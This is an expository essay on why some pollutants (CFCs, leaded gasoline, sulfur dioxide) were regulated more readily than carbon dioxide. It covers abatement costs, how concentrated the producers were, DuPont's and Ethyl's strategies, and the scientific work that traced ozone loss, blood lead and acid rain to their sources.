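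In 1990 the economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels calculated that cutting American carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below their level at the time by 2020, and keeping them there, would cost between $0.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion in present value. EPA's highest forecast for sulfur, $6.1 billion a year, has a present value of about $120 billion at a discount rate of 5 percent. Cutting carbon by a fifth thus looked at least six times, and possibly thirty times, as expensive as cutting power plants' sulfur by half. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern's review for the British government estimated that much deeper cuts worldwide would cost about 1 percent of global output a year by 2050, with a range from a small gain to a loss of more than 3 percent.

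### What clean electricity costs now

These estimates depended heavily on the price of alternatives to fossil fuel, which has since fallen greatly. The table gives two sets of global levelized costs for plants in 2025. A levelized cost is the cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it will produce, with later years discounted. One set comes from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), and the other from BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026).

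| New power plant | IRENA, dollars per megawatt-hour | Change since 2010 (IRENA) | BloombergNEF, dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 44 | −89 percent | 39 |
| Onshore wind | 33 | −71 percent | 40 |
| Offshore wind | 78 | −63 percent | 100 |
| Gas | about 50 to 100, depending on the price of gas | – | 102 |

IRENA found that solar costs did not change in 2025 and wind costs fell, while BloombergNEF found that both rose. Excluding China, IRENA's averages rise to $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind. Even so, IRENA reports that more than 90 percent of large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative.

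Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a fair comparison with coal must include storage. Large batteries that can run for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2025, 95 percent less than in 2010. In very sunny places, electricity from solar farms with enough batteries to supply power around the clock costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) sets the standard for such a system at 95 percent reliability, so another source must cover the remaining hours. Cloudy countries with long winters would need far more storage.

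A new solar farm can cost less than a new coal plant but more than continuing to run an old one, which is already paid for. BloombergNEF says renewables are now cheaper than running existing plants in some important markets. Poorer countries also face high interest rates. Solar and wind need no fuel, so most of their cost comes at the start, and builders have to borrow to cover it. Dardour and colleagues found that a country's economic conditions explain more than twice as much of the variation in financing costs as the choice of technology.

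### What remains expensive

Cheap electricity can replace gasoline in most cars and gas in most home heating. It does much less for cement, because more than half of the industry's carbon dioxide comes from the limestone rather than the fuel:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

A cement maker that ran its kiln entirely on solar power would still release carbon dioxide, and the main remedy is to capture it. A ton of cement typically releases about 0.6 tons of the gas, so capture at $200 per ton would add about $120 to a product that often sells for $100 to $150. By comparison, the utilities' worst forecast for cutting sulfur was a 13 percent increase in electricity rates.

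Most steelmakers use coal for heat and to remove oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can remove the oxygen instead, but making it without emissions is still expensive. Long-distance planes and ships need more energy than batteries of a practical weight can hold. Low-carbon jet fuel has generally cost at least twice as much as ordinary kerosene.

The cost of capturing carbon dioxide depends mainly on how concentrated the gas is, and Columbia Business School puts it at $25 to $340 per ton. Capture costs less at ethanol and ammonia plants, which release nearly pure carbon dioxide, than at cement and power plants, where the gas is mixed with a lot of nitrogen. BBVA's *Carbon capture and storage* (2026) finds that capture does not yet pay at current emission prices. An analyst in Down To Earth's *China boasts 70-90% carbon capture storage cost edge* says the cost for European power plants is prohibitive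 without government support. Chinese state companies claim to build capture projects for 55 to 70 percent less per ton.

Investment in carbon capture passed $5 billion in 2025, more than 15 times its 2020 level, according to the IEA's *Financing CCUS at Scale* (2026). But existing facilities capture only about 50 million tons a year, around 0.1 percent of the world's emissions from fossil fuels and cement.

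### Whether costs were low before governments acted

Congress passed the sulfur program in 1990 even though it looked much more expensive then than it does now. EPA's highest cost forecast was only about 0.1 percent of national income, compared with 1 percent or more in many estimates for deep cuts in carbon. Even if legislators were wrong about the cost of cutting sulfur by a factor of six, the country could easily afford it.

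Expected costs also affected how much the government was willing to cut. The White House looked for the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point beyond which each further ton becomes much more expensive to remove, and thought it was at 7 or 8 million tons. President George H. W. Bush chose 10 million, partly because trading was expected to lower costs and partly because a round number equal to half of power plants' emissions sounded serious. People who had worked on the law told a Harvard workshop in 2011 that probably neither the administration nor Congress would have accepted so large a cut without trading.

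Cost explains the timing of sulfur controls less well. Scrubbers and low-sulfur coal were both available in the 1970s, and since 1978 federal rules had effectively required scrubbers on new coal plants. The lowest 1983 cost forecast for compulsory scrubbers was only about a third higher than the top of EPA's range for the 1990 program. Congress rejected compulsory scrubbers but accepted the 1990 program, so something besides cost must have changed.

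Regulation seems to have caused most of the fall in the cost of CFC substitutes, but it did not cause most of the fall in the cost of cutting sulfur. The railroads would have cut their rates without any acid rain law. The law probably did encourage better scrubbers, whose cost fell by about half. Solar power is closer to the CFC case, because its price fell as governments subsidized it and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand. A forecast that assumed solar power would stay at its 1990 price would have greatly overestimated the cost of cutting carbon.

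However, forecasts of regulatory costs are not always too high. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predictions were too high for 12 and too low for 6. Often the total cost was lower than predicted because the rule had fallen short of its planned pollution reduction. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs, and a similar one for benefits. Such reviews also cover only the rules that governments adopted, so they cannot check forecasts that stopped a rule, as the forecasts for carbon did in the 1990s.

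## Few producers or many emitters

A forecast of high costs can stop a rule only if the people who would pay make themselves heard, and small groups usually find that easier than large ones. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965, and in 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson used the idea to sort regulatory disputes by whether costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Their theory can be used to argue either that having few producers makes a pollutant easier to control or that it makes it harder. It seems to support the common claim that governments could control CFCs and leaded gasoline because a few firms supplied them, and can't control carbon dioxide because billions of people emit it. But it also implies that a few firms can organize against a rule more easily than billions of emitters can.

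### Two opposite predictions

Suppose a rule would cost five manufacturers $100 million a year and bring 200 million people benefits worth $1 billion a year. Each manufacturer stands to lose $20 million, so any one of them would gain by paying $5 million for a lobbying campaign that blocked the rule, even if the other four paid nothing. Each member of the public stands to gain $5, hardly enough to justify writing a letter. In general, if the *n* members of a group share a total stake of *S* equally, one member will pay the full cost *L* of a campaign only if *S*/*n* > *L*. Only the manufacturers meet this condition, although the public has ten times as much at stake. Governments should therefore find it hard to regulate an industry with few producers.

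A rule is cheaper to enforce when there are few producers. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year and inspecting one site costs $1,000 a year. Inspecting five factories would cost $5,000, while inspecting two million small users would cost $2 billion, twice what the rule is worth. A government can also negotiate with five firms in one room, and each firm can see whether its rivals are complying.

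Wilson's scheme has four combinations.

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Many people pay | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on public opinion | Client politics: those who benefit lobby for the rule, and hardly anyone opposes it |
| A few pay | Entrepreneurial politics: those who pay resist, so the rule needs a crisis or a determined campaigner | Interest-group politics: two organized sides bargain |

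Regulation sometimes benefits the producers it covers. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, call a case "Olsonian" when a few firms bear the costs of regulation and many people share the benefits. They expect rules in these cases to be unstable because the firms keep fighting them. They call a case "Stiglerian," after the economist George Stigler, when the regulated firms benefit and the costs are widely dispersed. Rules in Stiglerian cases tend to last because the firms lobby for them.

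### How many producers there were

| Pollutant | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, world, 1981 | 19 companies made about 84 percent of the two main CFCs | hundreds of millions of households, plus factories and shops |
| Lead additives, United States, 1979 | 4 companies | over 100 million cars |
| Carbon dioxide, world, 2024 | 166 producers supplied the fuel and cement behind 80 percent of fossil emissions | billions of people |

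The CFC count comes from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982). The percentage is approximate because the association had to guess Soviet output. Three firms dominated in the United States, where the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists baseline CFC-11 allowances of 32 million kilograms for DuPont, 23 million for Allied-Signal and 22 million for Elf Atochem. The Federal Trade Commission (1979) found only four sellers of lead additives in the country: Ethyl, DuPont, PPG and Nalco.

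CFCs, leaded gasoline and fossil fuels have all had a huge number of users. Governments controlled CFCs and lead by regulating the firms that supplied them. The Montreal Protocol limited each country's production of CFCs plus imports minus exports, so regulators didn't have to monitor individual users. Governments could limit carbon in a similar way, by regulating fossil fuels at mines, wells and ports.

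Sulfur dioxide is different because the power plants were themselves the emitters, and the number of emitters did limit what the government tried to control. According to Joskow and Schmalensee's *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, EPA had to work out allowances for 3,842 existing and planned electric units. That was manageable, but Congress never seriously considered requiring the factories, smelters and boilers that produced the other 30 percent of emissions to join the allowance market. These sources were generally smaller and more varied, and nobody had consistent records of their emissions.

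Fossil fuel production is far more concentrated than fossil fuel use. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 38 five years earlier. Nearly 90 percent of the emissions it assigns to producers come from customers burning the fuel. Still, no single company is as dominant as DuPont was in CFCs. Saudi Aramco, the largest, accounts for 4.3 percent, and the top ten together account for 27.6 percent, slightly more than DuPont's share of the world's CFC production capacity.

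The ten largest companies are all wholly or mostly state-owned, so governments that restricted them would reduce their own income. At the November 2025 climate conference, more than 80 countries led by the European Union proposed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India, where nine of the ten companies have their headquarters, were among the countries that blocked it.

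### How DuPont came to support limits

Maxwell and Briscoe report that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Multinational Monitor (1990) reports that after Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, the company defended CFCs in full-page newspaper advertisements and said that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont and other manufacturers spent $3 million to $5 million on research, and DuPont promised to stop production if credible studies showed a significant threat.

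Customers began giving up CFCs before the government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Between 1976 and 1981, CFC sales for spray cans by companies that reported to the Chemical Manufacturers Association fell from 953 million pounds to 489 million. American producers were left with too many factories. They gave large customers steep discounts and could not raise prices faster than inflation for more than a decade, which made CFCs a low-profit business.

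DuPont nevertheless kept fighting regulation. When EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its controls beyond sprays, the company helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The threat of new controls receded under Reagan, and DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes.

By the mid-1980s, growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost spray sales. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the head of the Alliance expected strict American rules unless industry acted first. In September the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont followed.

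Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also saw a better business in the substitutes. It expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, more than the 2 to 5 times that manufacturers had mentioned earlier. Few firms could compete because the substitutes were difficult to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. The large producers also planned to specialize in different compounds.

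A firm could earn more by selling less. Suppose, using invented figures, that it sells 100 tonnes of a CFC at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 5 percent as profit, or $5,000. Limits then force its customers to switch, and some leave for other technologies, but the firm sells 40 tonnes of a substitute at $7,000 a tonne and keeps 15 percent, or $42,000. It could not make this change alone, because customers would keep buying the cheaper CFC from its rivals.

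In *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) call such cases "cartelization by regulation," which can serve the public at the expense of consumers and would-be competitors. For CFCs, the main losers among producers were small firms, especially in developing countries, that could not make the new chemicals. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that chemical companies "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." Limits on an old product raise its price, and its successor starts with few competitors. About twenty years after backing limits on CFCs, DuPont backed a phase-out of HFCs, which it had developed as replacements.

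### Why Imperial Chemical Industries held back

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British producer, had much the same long-term prospects as DuPont, but more to lose in the short term. European governments had not banned CFC sprays, so ICI and its French competitor Atochem kept selling CFCs for them. In 1987 sprays still accounted for about half of the European Community's use of the two main CFCs, and the Community exported nearly 30 percent of what it made. That year its producers reluctantly accepted a ceiling on world production, but only one high enough to allow some growth.

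Making CFCs gave a company no particular advantage in selling the cheap replacements for CFC sprays, so European companies would lose half of their home market and get little of it back. DuPont had already faced this problem in the 1970s, when it too resisted spray restrictions and a spokesman complained that the timetable left it "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products."

ICI could expect to sell replacement refrigerants, and it moved quickly once limits were certain. In November 1988 it announced plans for a factory to make HFC-134a. When DuPont promised that year to stop making CFCs altogether, ICI's Mike Harris was unimpressed and said it had long been clear that they would eventually disappear.

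### Profit, science and the threat of regulation

DuPont said it had simply followed the science. McFarland had been the only industry member of the panel whose report came out less than a week before DuPont decided, in March 1988, to give up CFCs. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Profit alone can't explain the timing, because CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s and DuPont had shelved the substitutes even though they would always have sold for more.

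But the scientific evidence can't explain DuPont's position in 1986, because researchers had not yet settled whether chlorine was causing the Antarctic hole, and DuPont said that current emissions posed no imminent danger. The company wanted 20 or 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. By March 1988, DuPont had been moving toward substitutes for two years, and its vice president for external affairs was warning that competitors would announce a phase-out first if DuPont did not.

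INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s. The most likely reason is that it did not yet expect broad regulation. In 1986, the ozone hole and rising demand made strict American rules probable, which would have bound DuPont but not ICI. A treaty would bind both companies and create a world market for substitutes. Science and the threat of domestic law pushed DuPont to act, and the prospect of profit made a treaty more attractive than fighting regulation again. The surge in patents that Dugoua found after 1987 fits this order of events.

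Maxwell and Briscoe similarly conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. Their account relies partly on DuPont officials, who said that expiring patents played no part in the decision. DuPont's profits were less certain than it had hoped. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall that producers would earn as CFCs became scarce, and it restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand.

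### Ethyl Corporation and forty years of research

Tetraethyl lead had even fewer producers than CFCs, and they used their position to defend it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey jointly owned the Ethyl company, which sold the additive that DuPont manufactured. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could capture a fifth of the American market and earn about $36 million a year, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. Within a decade the profits were ten times that. By about 1940 roughly 70 percent of American gasoline contained Ethyl's product, according to Time's *A Knock for Ethyl*.

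From the mid-1920s to the mid-1960s, these companies also dominated research on the safety of leaded gasoline. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran the field's leading laboratory, at the University of Cincinnati, with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. He held that everyone naturally has some lead in their body, that it is harmless below a certain level, and that anyone who wanted restrictions had to prove harm. Hardly anyone outside the industry had the money or access to factory workers needed to check his results. According to Multinational Monitor, General Motors' research director had assured the president of the American Medical Association that even prolonged exposure to exhaust from leaded fuel carried no danger of lead poisoning.

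Olson's theory predicts this behavior. A few firms had billions of dollars at stake, and each could afford research that protected its sales. They also had little to gain from the replacement, because refiners could raise octane without buying an additive. Ethyl had a possible successor, a manganese compound called MMT, but regulators kept it out of American unleaded gasoline from the late 1970s until 1995. Ethyl, DuPont and the other producers sued to overturn EPA's 1973 lead rule. Their control of the science had weakened by then, and they later lost allies because of the split among refiners.

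The producers that remained tried to earn what they could from a shrinking market. In the 1990s the world's two largest, Octel and Ethyl, agreed to close an Ethyl plant and have Octel supply Ethyl instead. The Federal Trade Commission charged that the agreement broke antitrust law, and the companies settled.

### Why oil and coal companies could not copy DuPont

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs. Worldwide CFC sales were about $1 billion a year, while DuPont, which also made nylon and had bought an oil company, had sales of about $30 billion in 1987. Most coal and oil companies have little else to sell, and much of their value is in fuel still underground. The campaign group Oil Change International estimates in *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) that existing oil, gas and coal projects would produce nearly seven times the emissions compatible with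 1.5°C of warming. If the group is right, meeting that limit would mean leaving about six sevenths of this fuel in the ground, though a 2°C limit would mean leaving much less.

Companies outside the oil industry make most of the replacements for fossil fuels. Solar panels and batteries come mainly from Chinese factories, and knowing how to find oil is little help in making them. CFC substitutes were expensive chemicals that few firms could produce, whereas solar panels are a commodity whose price has fallen sharply, which gives an oil company little reason to enter the business. BP and Shell both made solar panels but gave up. Some companies can make the switch. Ørsted, a majority state-owned Danish energy company, sold its oil and gas fields in 2017 and became the largest developer of offshore wind farms, but it already built power plants and had experience working at sea.

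Carbon capture is the climate technology that suits oil companies best, because it needs pipelines, wells and knowledge of underground rock. They have promoted it while opposing many other climate policies. Carpenter and Allen (2026) call it a false solution in *Climate Fraud 101*, a collection of 101 documents. They argue that major oil and gas companies knew of the danger of climate change as early as 1957 and later spread doubt about the science. The publisher, the Center for Climate Integrity, helps communities seek money from these companies and chose the documents to make a case, so they are better evidence of what some companies and lobby groups did than of how the whole industry behaved.

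InfluenceMap grades companies' influence on climate policy from A+ to F. It assessed nine of the ten largest investor-owned producers. None scored above C, and five scored D or lower, including ExxonMobil (D) and Chevron (D−). State-owned companies scored slightly worse but lobbied less visibly, perhaps because they can speak to their governments as part of the state.

Climate policy can face opposition from millions of fuel users as well as from a few large producers. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that a concentrated group would bear the costs of preventing climate change, but a carbon tax also affects everyone who drives or heats a home. In December 2018 the French government abandoned a planned increase in fuel taxes after weeks of protests by drivers. Olson's theory would not have predicted that so many people with fairly small individual losses would organize, though social media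 had made organizing much easier.

### Buying consent with free allowances

The owners of high-sulfur coal mines had no replacement to sell either, since the cleaner coal mostly came from other regions. At first they got rules that protected them. A late-1970s rule required scrubbers even on new plants that burned low-sulfur coal, which removed much of the reason to buy it. Joskow and Schmalensee note that the requirement satisfied environmentalists, high-sulfur coal interests and Midwestern utilities.

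Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, blocked acid rain bills as Senate majority leader. George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the Midwest's power plants, replaced him in January 1989. That change and a new president who wanted a law help explain why Congress passed acid rain controls in 1990 after rejecting them for a decade.

The new law also let Congress hand out emission allowances, which it expected to be worth about $5 billion a year, near the top of EPA's forecast of the program's cost. Utilities still had to pay for cutting sulfur, but the free allowances meant they did not have to buy the right to emit what remained. Every state except Idaho, Alaska and Hawaii had plants that would receive allowances, and Congress wrote about 30 provisions to divide up the allowances for 2000 to 2009.

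Joskow and Schmalensee compared each state's actual share of allowances with what simpler formulas would have given it, and found that the states that mined and burned high-sulfur coal received fewer. This suggests that the allowances did not win the consent of the biggest losers, since those states should then have received extra. Some may have accepted fewer allowances after 2000 in return for more in the program's first five years. Others seem to have cared more about miners and the demand for local coal, which the bonus allowances for scrubbers protected. But in March 1990 the Senate rejected, by a single vote, Byrd's plan to compensate miners who lost their jobs.

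Joskow and Schmalensee also simulated votes in both houses and found that the final division of allowances would probably have beaten the plausible alternatives. Schmalensee had helped to prepare the administration's proposals, but the result does not reflect well on them. It suggests that free allowances helped to hold together a majority, which then outvoted the states with the most to lose. Free allowances were less effective in passing climate legislation. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a climate bill that would initially have given away about 85 percent of its allowances, but the Senate never voted on it.

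### Who would sell the replacement

| Product | Main replacement | Who would sell it | How leading producers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in spray cans, 1970s | propane, butane, pumps | mostly other companies | opposed limits |
| CFCs in refrigeration, from 1986 | HCFCs and HFCs | DuPont, ICI and a few others | DuPont supported international limits, and ICI came to accept them |
| Tetraethyl lead | further refining | oil refiners | fought limits in court |
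| High-sulfur coal | low-sulfur coal, scrubbers | other mines, equipment makers | opposed limits, then sought rules favoring scrubbers |
| Fossil fuels | solar and wind power, batteries | mostly other companies | mostly opposed limits |

The number of producers can't explain this pattern, because the same few firms sold CFCs for sprays and for refrigerators. A better explanation is whether the leading producers could profit from the replacements. DuPont fought limits on CFC sprays and on lead, where other firms would supply most of the replacements, but supported limits on refrigerants, where it expected to supply them itself. The comparison is imperfect because the science had also advanced by 1986.

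Governments can act without the producers' support, as they did on lead and sulfur, but it usually takes longer. About fifty years passed between the first warnings about leaded gasoline and the first federal limits on it. The Montreal Protocol was ready to sign one year after DuPont began supporting limits on CFCs.

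## Tracing the harm to its source

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if they turned out to be a significant threat, but it didn't say what would count as proof. Anyone who blames a pollutant may have to show that there is damage, that the substance caused it, and whose emissions were responsible. The table gives rough dates for when scientists had convincing evidence on each point, alongside some early controls.

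| Pollutant | Is there damage? | Did this substance cause it? | Whose emissions? | Early controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1985 over Antarctica, 1988 over the north | 1987–88 | known from production records | 1978 spray bans, 1987 treaty |
| Lead in gasoline | 1980s, for children with ordinary exposure | about 1982, as the main source of lead in blood | known from sales records | 1973 US rule |
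| Sulfur dioxide | around 1970, for lakes | 1970s | 1977, between countries | 1985 treaty, 1990 US law |
| Carbon dioxide | by 2007, for warming itself | 1995 (detectable) to 2021 (unequivocal) | known from fuel records | 1997 treaty |

### Signing a treaty on a theory

Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper predicted damage that nobody had observed. As Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, two other scientists studying rocket exhaust had calculated in 1973 that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Those scientists knew of very little chlorine in the stratosphere, but Molina and Rowland realized that CFCs would carry it there.

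The predicted ozone loss kept changing as chemists remeasured the reactions. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that constant CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer. It raised the figure to about 16 percent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. The danger therefore seemed to be shrinking shortly before the treaty talks began. Benedick recalls that thirty years of ozone measurements also showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and that the few available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down.

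In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40 percent since the 1960s, which no model had predicted. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, says researchers quickly agreed that CFCs were to blame. But Benedick remembers most scientists treating the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. The research plan for the 1987 Antarctic expedition, published by NOAA, supports Benedick. It lists two kinds of explanation as still open, a chemical one and a change in air circulation that had brought up ozone-poor air from below.

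Of the two explanations, only the chemical one required far more chlorine monoxide (ClO) than normal. ClO forms when a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule. In 1986 Susan Solomon of NOAA and her colleagues proposed that the extra ClO could come from reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones.

To find out what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, NASA flew a converted spy plane into it from southern Chile. NOAA's comparison of two flights shows that on August 23, 1987, at the end of the polar night, chlorine monoxide rose sharply south of 65 degrees, but ozone stayed level. By September 16 the sun had returned, and ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Inside the hole, chlorine monoxide reached about 500 times its normal level, according to C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine. A change in air circulation could have lowered ozone,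 but it would not explain why the loss followed the chlorine so closely, or why the chlorine was there first.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the day of the second flight, about two weeks before the expedition announced its preliminary results. NOAA's *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole*, like many popular histories, nevertheless puts the explanation before the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* more defensibly claims that the discovery of the hole spurred governments on. The discovery alarmed the public, but the talks had already begun. As EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out, governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, which opened the way to a treaty with limits, two months before the British paper appeared.

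The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reanalyzed nearly all the existing ozone measurements instead of relying on published results. After allowing for natural cycles, the panel reported in March 1988 that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent between 1969 and 1986, and by up to 6.2 percent in winter. It also rejected a widely reported claim, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1 percent of its ozone every year. Part of the satellite instruments had degraded, and earlier analysts had corrected for it wrongly.

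The panel concluded that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole, and that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. This is more cautious than Benedick's account, which says the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute," but the evidence was still much better than what negotiators had in Montreal. Anderson, a Harvard chemist, had measured the chlorine monoxide, and the *James G. Anderson Tribute* (2016) credits his graph of the September flight with helping to bring about the stricter London agreement of 1990, though CFC substitutes were also further along by then.

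### Lead in gasoline and lead in blood

Nobody disputed that a large dose of lead was poisonous. People disagreed about whether the smaller amounts in most people's bodies did any harm, and how much of that lead came from gasoline. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the judges who struck down EPA's lead limits that year required facts showing that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount endangered a substantial part of the population. The full court restored the limits the following year, deciding that a significant risk was enough. The evidence had hardly changed, but the judges disagreed about how much of it the law required.

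Better evidence came from a national health survey that collected blood from about 10,000 people between 1976 and 1980. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the same court described the survey's main finding, that average blood lead fell from 16 micrograms per deciliter to less than 10 as refiners' use of lead fell from 105,000 tons per half-year to 50,000. Both also rose every summer, when Americans drive more.

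Schwartz and his colleagues at EPA used regression to separate the effect of gasoline from that of age, income, diet, smoking, occupation and other factors. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that

blood lead = 2.14 × *G* + the effect of everything else

where *G* is the amount of lead burned in gasoline nationwide, in hundreds of metric tons a day. Average use during the survey was 426 tons a day, so gasoline accounted for 2.14 × 4.26, or about 9 micrograms per deciliter. This was around 60 percent of the lead in Americans' blood.

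Blood lead and the use of leaded gasoline could have fallen together by coincidence, so the analysts tested other explanations. Lead in food had not declined. Old paint was an unlikely cause because adults, who generally don't eat paint, had a 37 percent drop in blood lead, almost as large as children's. Timing also pointed to gasoline. Half the lead in a person's blood disappears in about a month, and the previous month's gasoline sales predicted blood lead better than sales in the current month or two months earlier. If the decline in gasoline had only coincided with the real cause, sales in all three months should have predicted blood lead equally well.

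An experiment in Turin, Italy, physically traced lead from gasoline into people's blood. Lead is a mix of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, and the mix varies from mine to mine. Researchers had refiners switch to lead with an unusual mix, then tracked how the mix changed in the air and in residents' blood. They concluded that gasoline supplied at least a quarter of the lead in residents' blood. This share is smaller than the American estimate, but it is a minimum because the mix in the blood was still changing when the experiment ended.

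Industry critics objected that the American survey was not meant to measure a trend. Its mobile clinics moved from town to town, so the people tested in 1980 lived in different places from those tested in 1976. When Schwartz and colleagues added a separate term for each of 48 locations, the estimated effect of gasoline changed by only about 5 percent. Small refiners argued in court that they sold mostly in rural areas and so did little harm to city children. But blood lead had fallen just as sharply in the countryside, and the court calculated from the refiners' own figures that at least 39 percent of their gasoline went to cities.

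### What lead did to children's intelligence

When EPA set a limit on airborne lead in 1978, nobody had shown that lead affected children's thinking at blood levels below 50 micrograms per deciliter (D.C. Circuit 2010), and few American children had levels that high. The following year Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist in Boston, published a study of children who had never shown signs of lead poisoning. He measured the lead in their baby teeth, which store it for years, because a blood test mainly reflects recent exposure.

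Needleman collected teeth from more than 2,000 first and second graders in two towns near Boston and compared 58 children whose teeth had a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth had little. After he adjusted for differences between their families, the high-lead group scored about 4 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers who did not know the lead levels also rated more than 2,000 children, and the more lead a child had, the more likely the teacher was to call the child distractible or disorganized.

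The psychologist Claire Ernhart, who received some of her research money from the lead industry, said Needleman had excluded too many children and not controlled well enough for family background. In 1983 an expert committee convened by EPA decided that his results neither supported nor refuted his conclusion. Needleman reanalyzed the data, and EPA later accepted the study. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist accused him of scientific misconduct. A University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared him the next year, though it criticized how he had described his selection of children.

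Other researchers eventually settled most of the argument by following children from birth. In 2005 an international group pooled seven such studies, covering 1,333 children, and found that IQ fell by about 4 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter. The United States had banned lead in gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. In 2003, Newell and Rogers described the size of the effects at low exposure as still in dispute.

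Some of the best evidence against leaded gasoline existed only because its use was falling, partly as a result of EPA's rules. This is a problem for anyone who wants proof before regulation, because if the government had waited for that evidence, researchers would have had a smaller fall to measure.

### Whose sulfur fell on Norway

Nobody had to trace particular molecules of CFCs or lead to their source. CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from Japan does the same damage as a tonne from France, and the manufacturers knew how much they had sold. But sulfur comes down within days, so the damage depends on where it was emitted and which way the wind blows.

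Odén used records from a network of stations that had collected rain across Europe since the 1950s to show that a zone of acid rain had spread outward from Britain, West Germany and the Low Countries. In a Swedish newspaper in 1967, he called it a chemical war between the nations of Europe. The accused countries were doubtful, and in 1972 eleven governments began a joint study through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its 1977 report found that in five countries, including Norway and Sweden, more than half of the sulfur came from abroad. A permanent United Nations program then took over the work.

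Its computer model followed parcels of air across a map of Europe. Each parcel picked up sulfur dioxide from the places it crossed, turned some of it into sulfate and lost some to the ground and to rain. Modelers repeated this for a whole year of weather and added up the results for each pair of countries:

*D*ⱼ = *t*₁ⱼ*E*₁ + *t*₂ⱼ*E*₂ + … + *B*ⱼ

Here *D*ⱼ is the sulfur that falls on country *j*, *E*₁ is the sulfur country 1 emits, *t*₁ⱼ is the fraction of that sulfur that lands on *j*, and *B*ⱼ is sulfur of unknown origin. Diplomats called the full table of results the blame matrix. This invented example shows one column, in thousands of tonnes a year.

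| Source | Emissions | Share landing on country N | Sulfur landing on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2,000 | 3 percent | 60 |
| Country B | 1,000 | 4 percent | 40 |
| Country N | 50 | 20 percent | 10 |
| Unknown | – | – | 20 |
| Total | – | – | 130 |

Country N would receive only 8 percent less sulfur if it shut down all its own sources, but 23 percent less if country A halved its emissions. Norway was in roughly this position, and Britain was one of the main sources of its sulfur.

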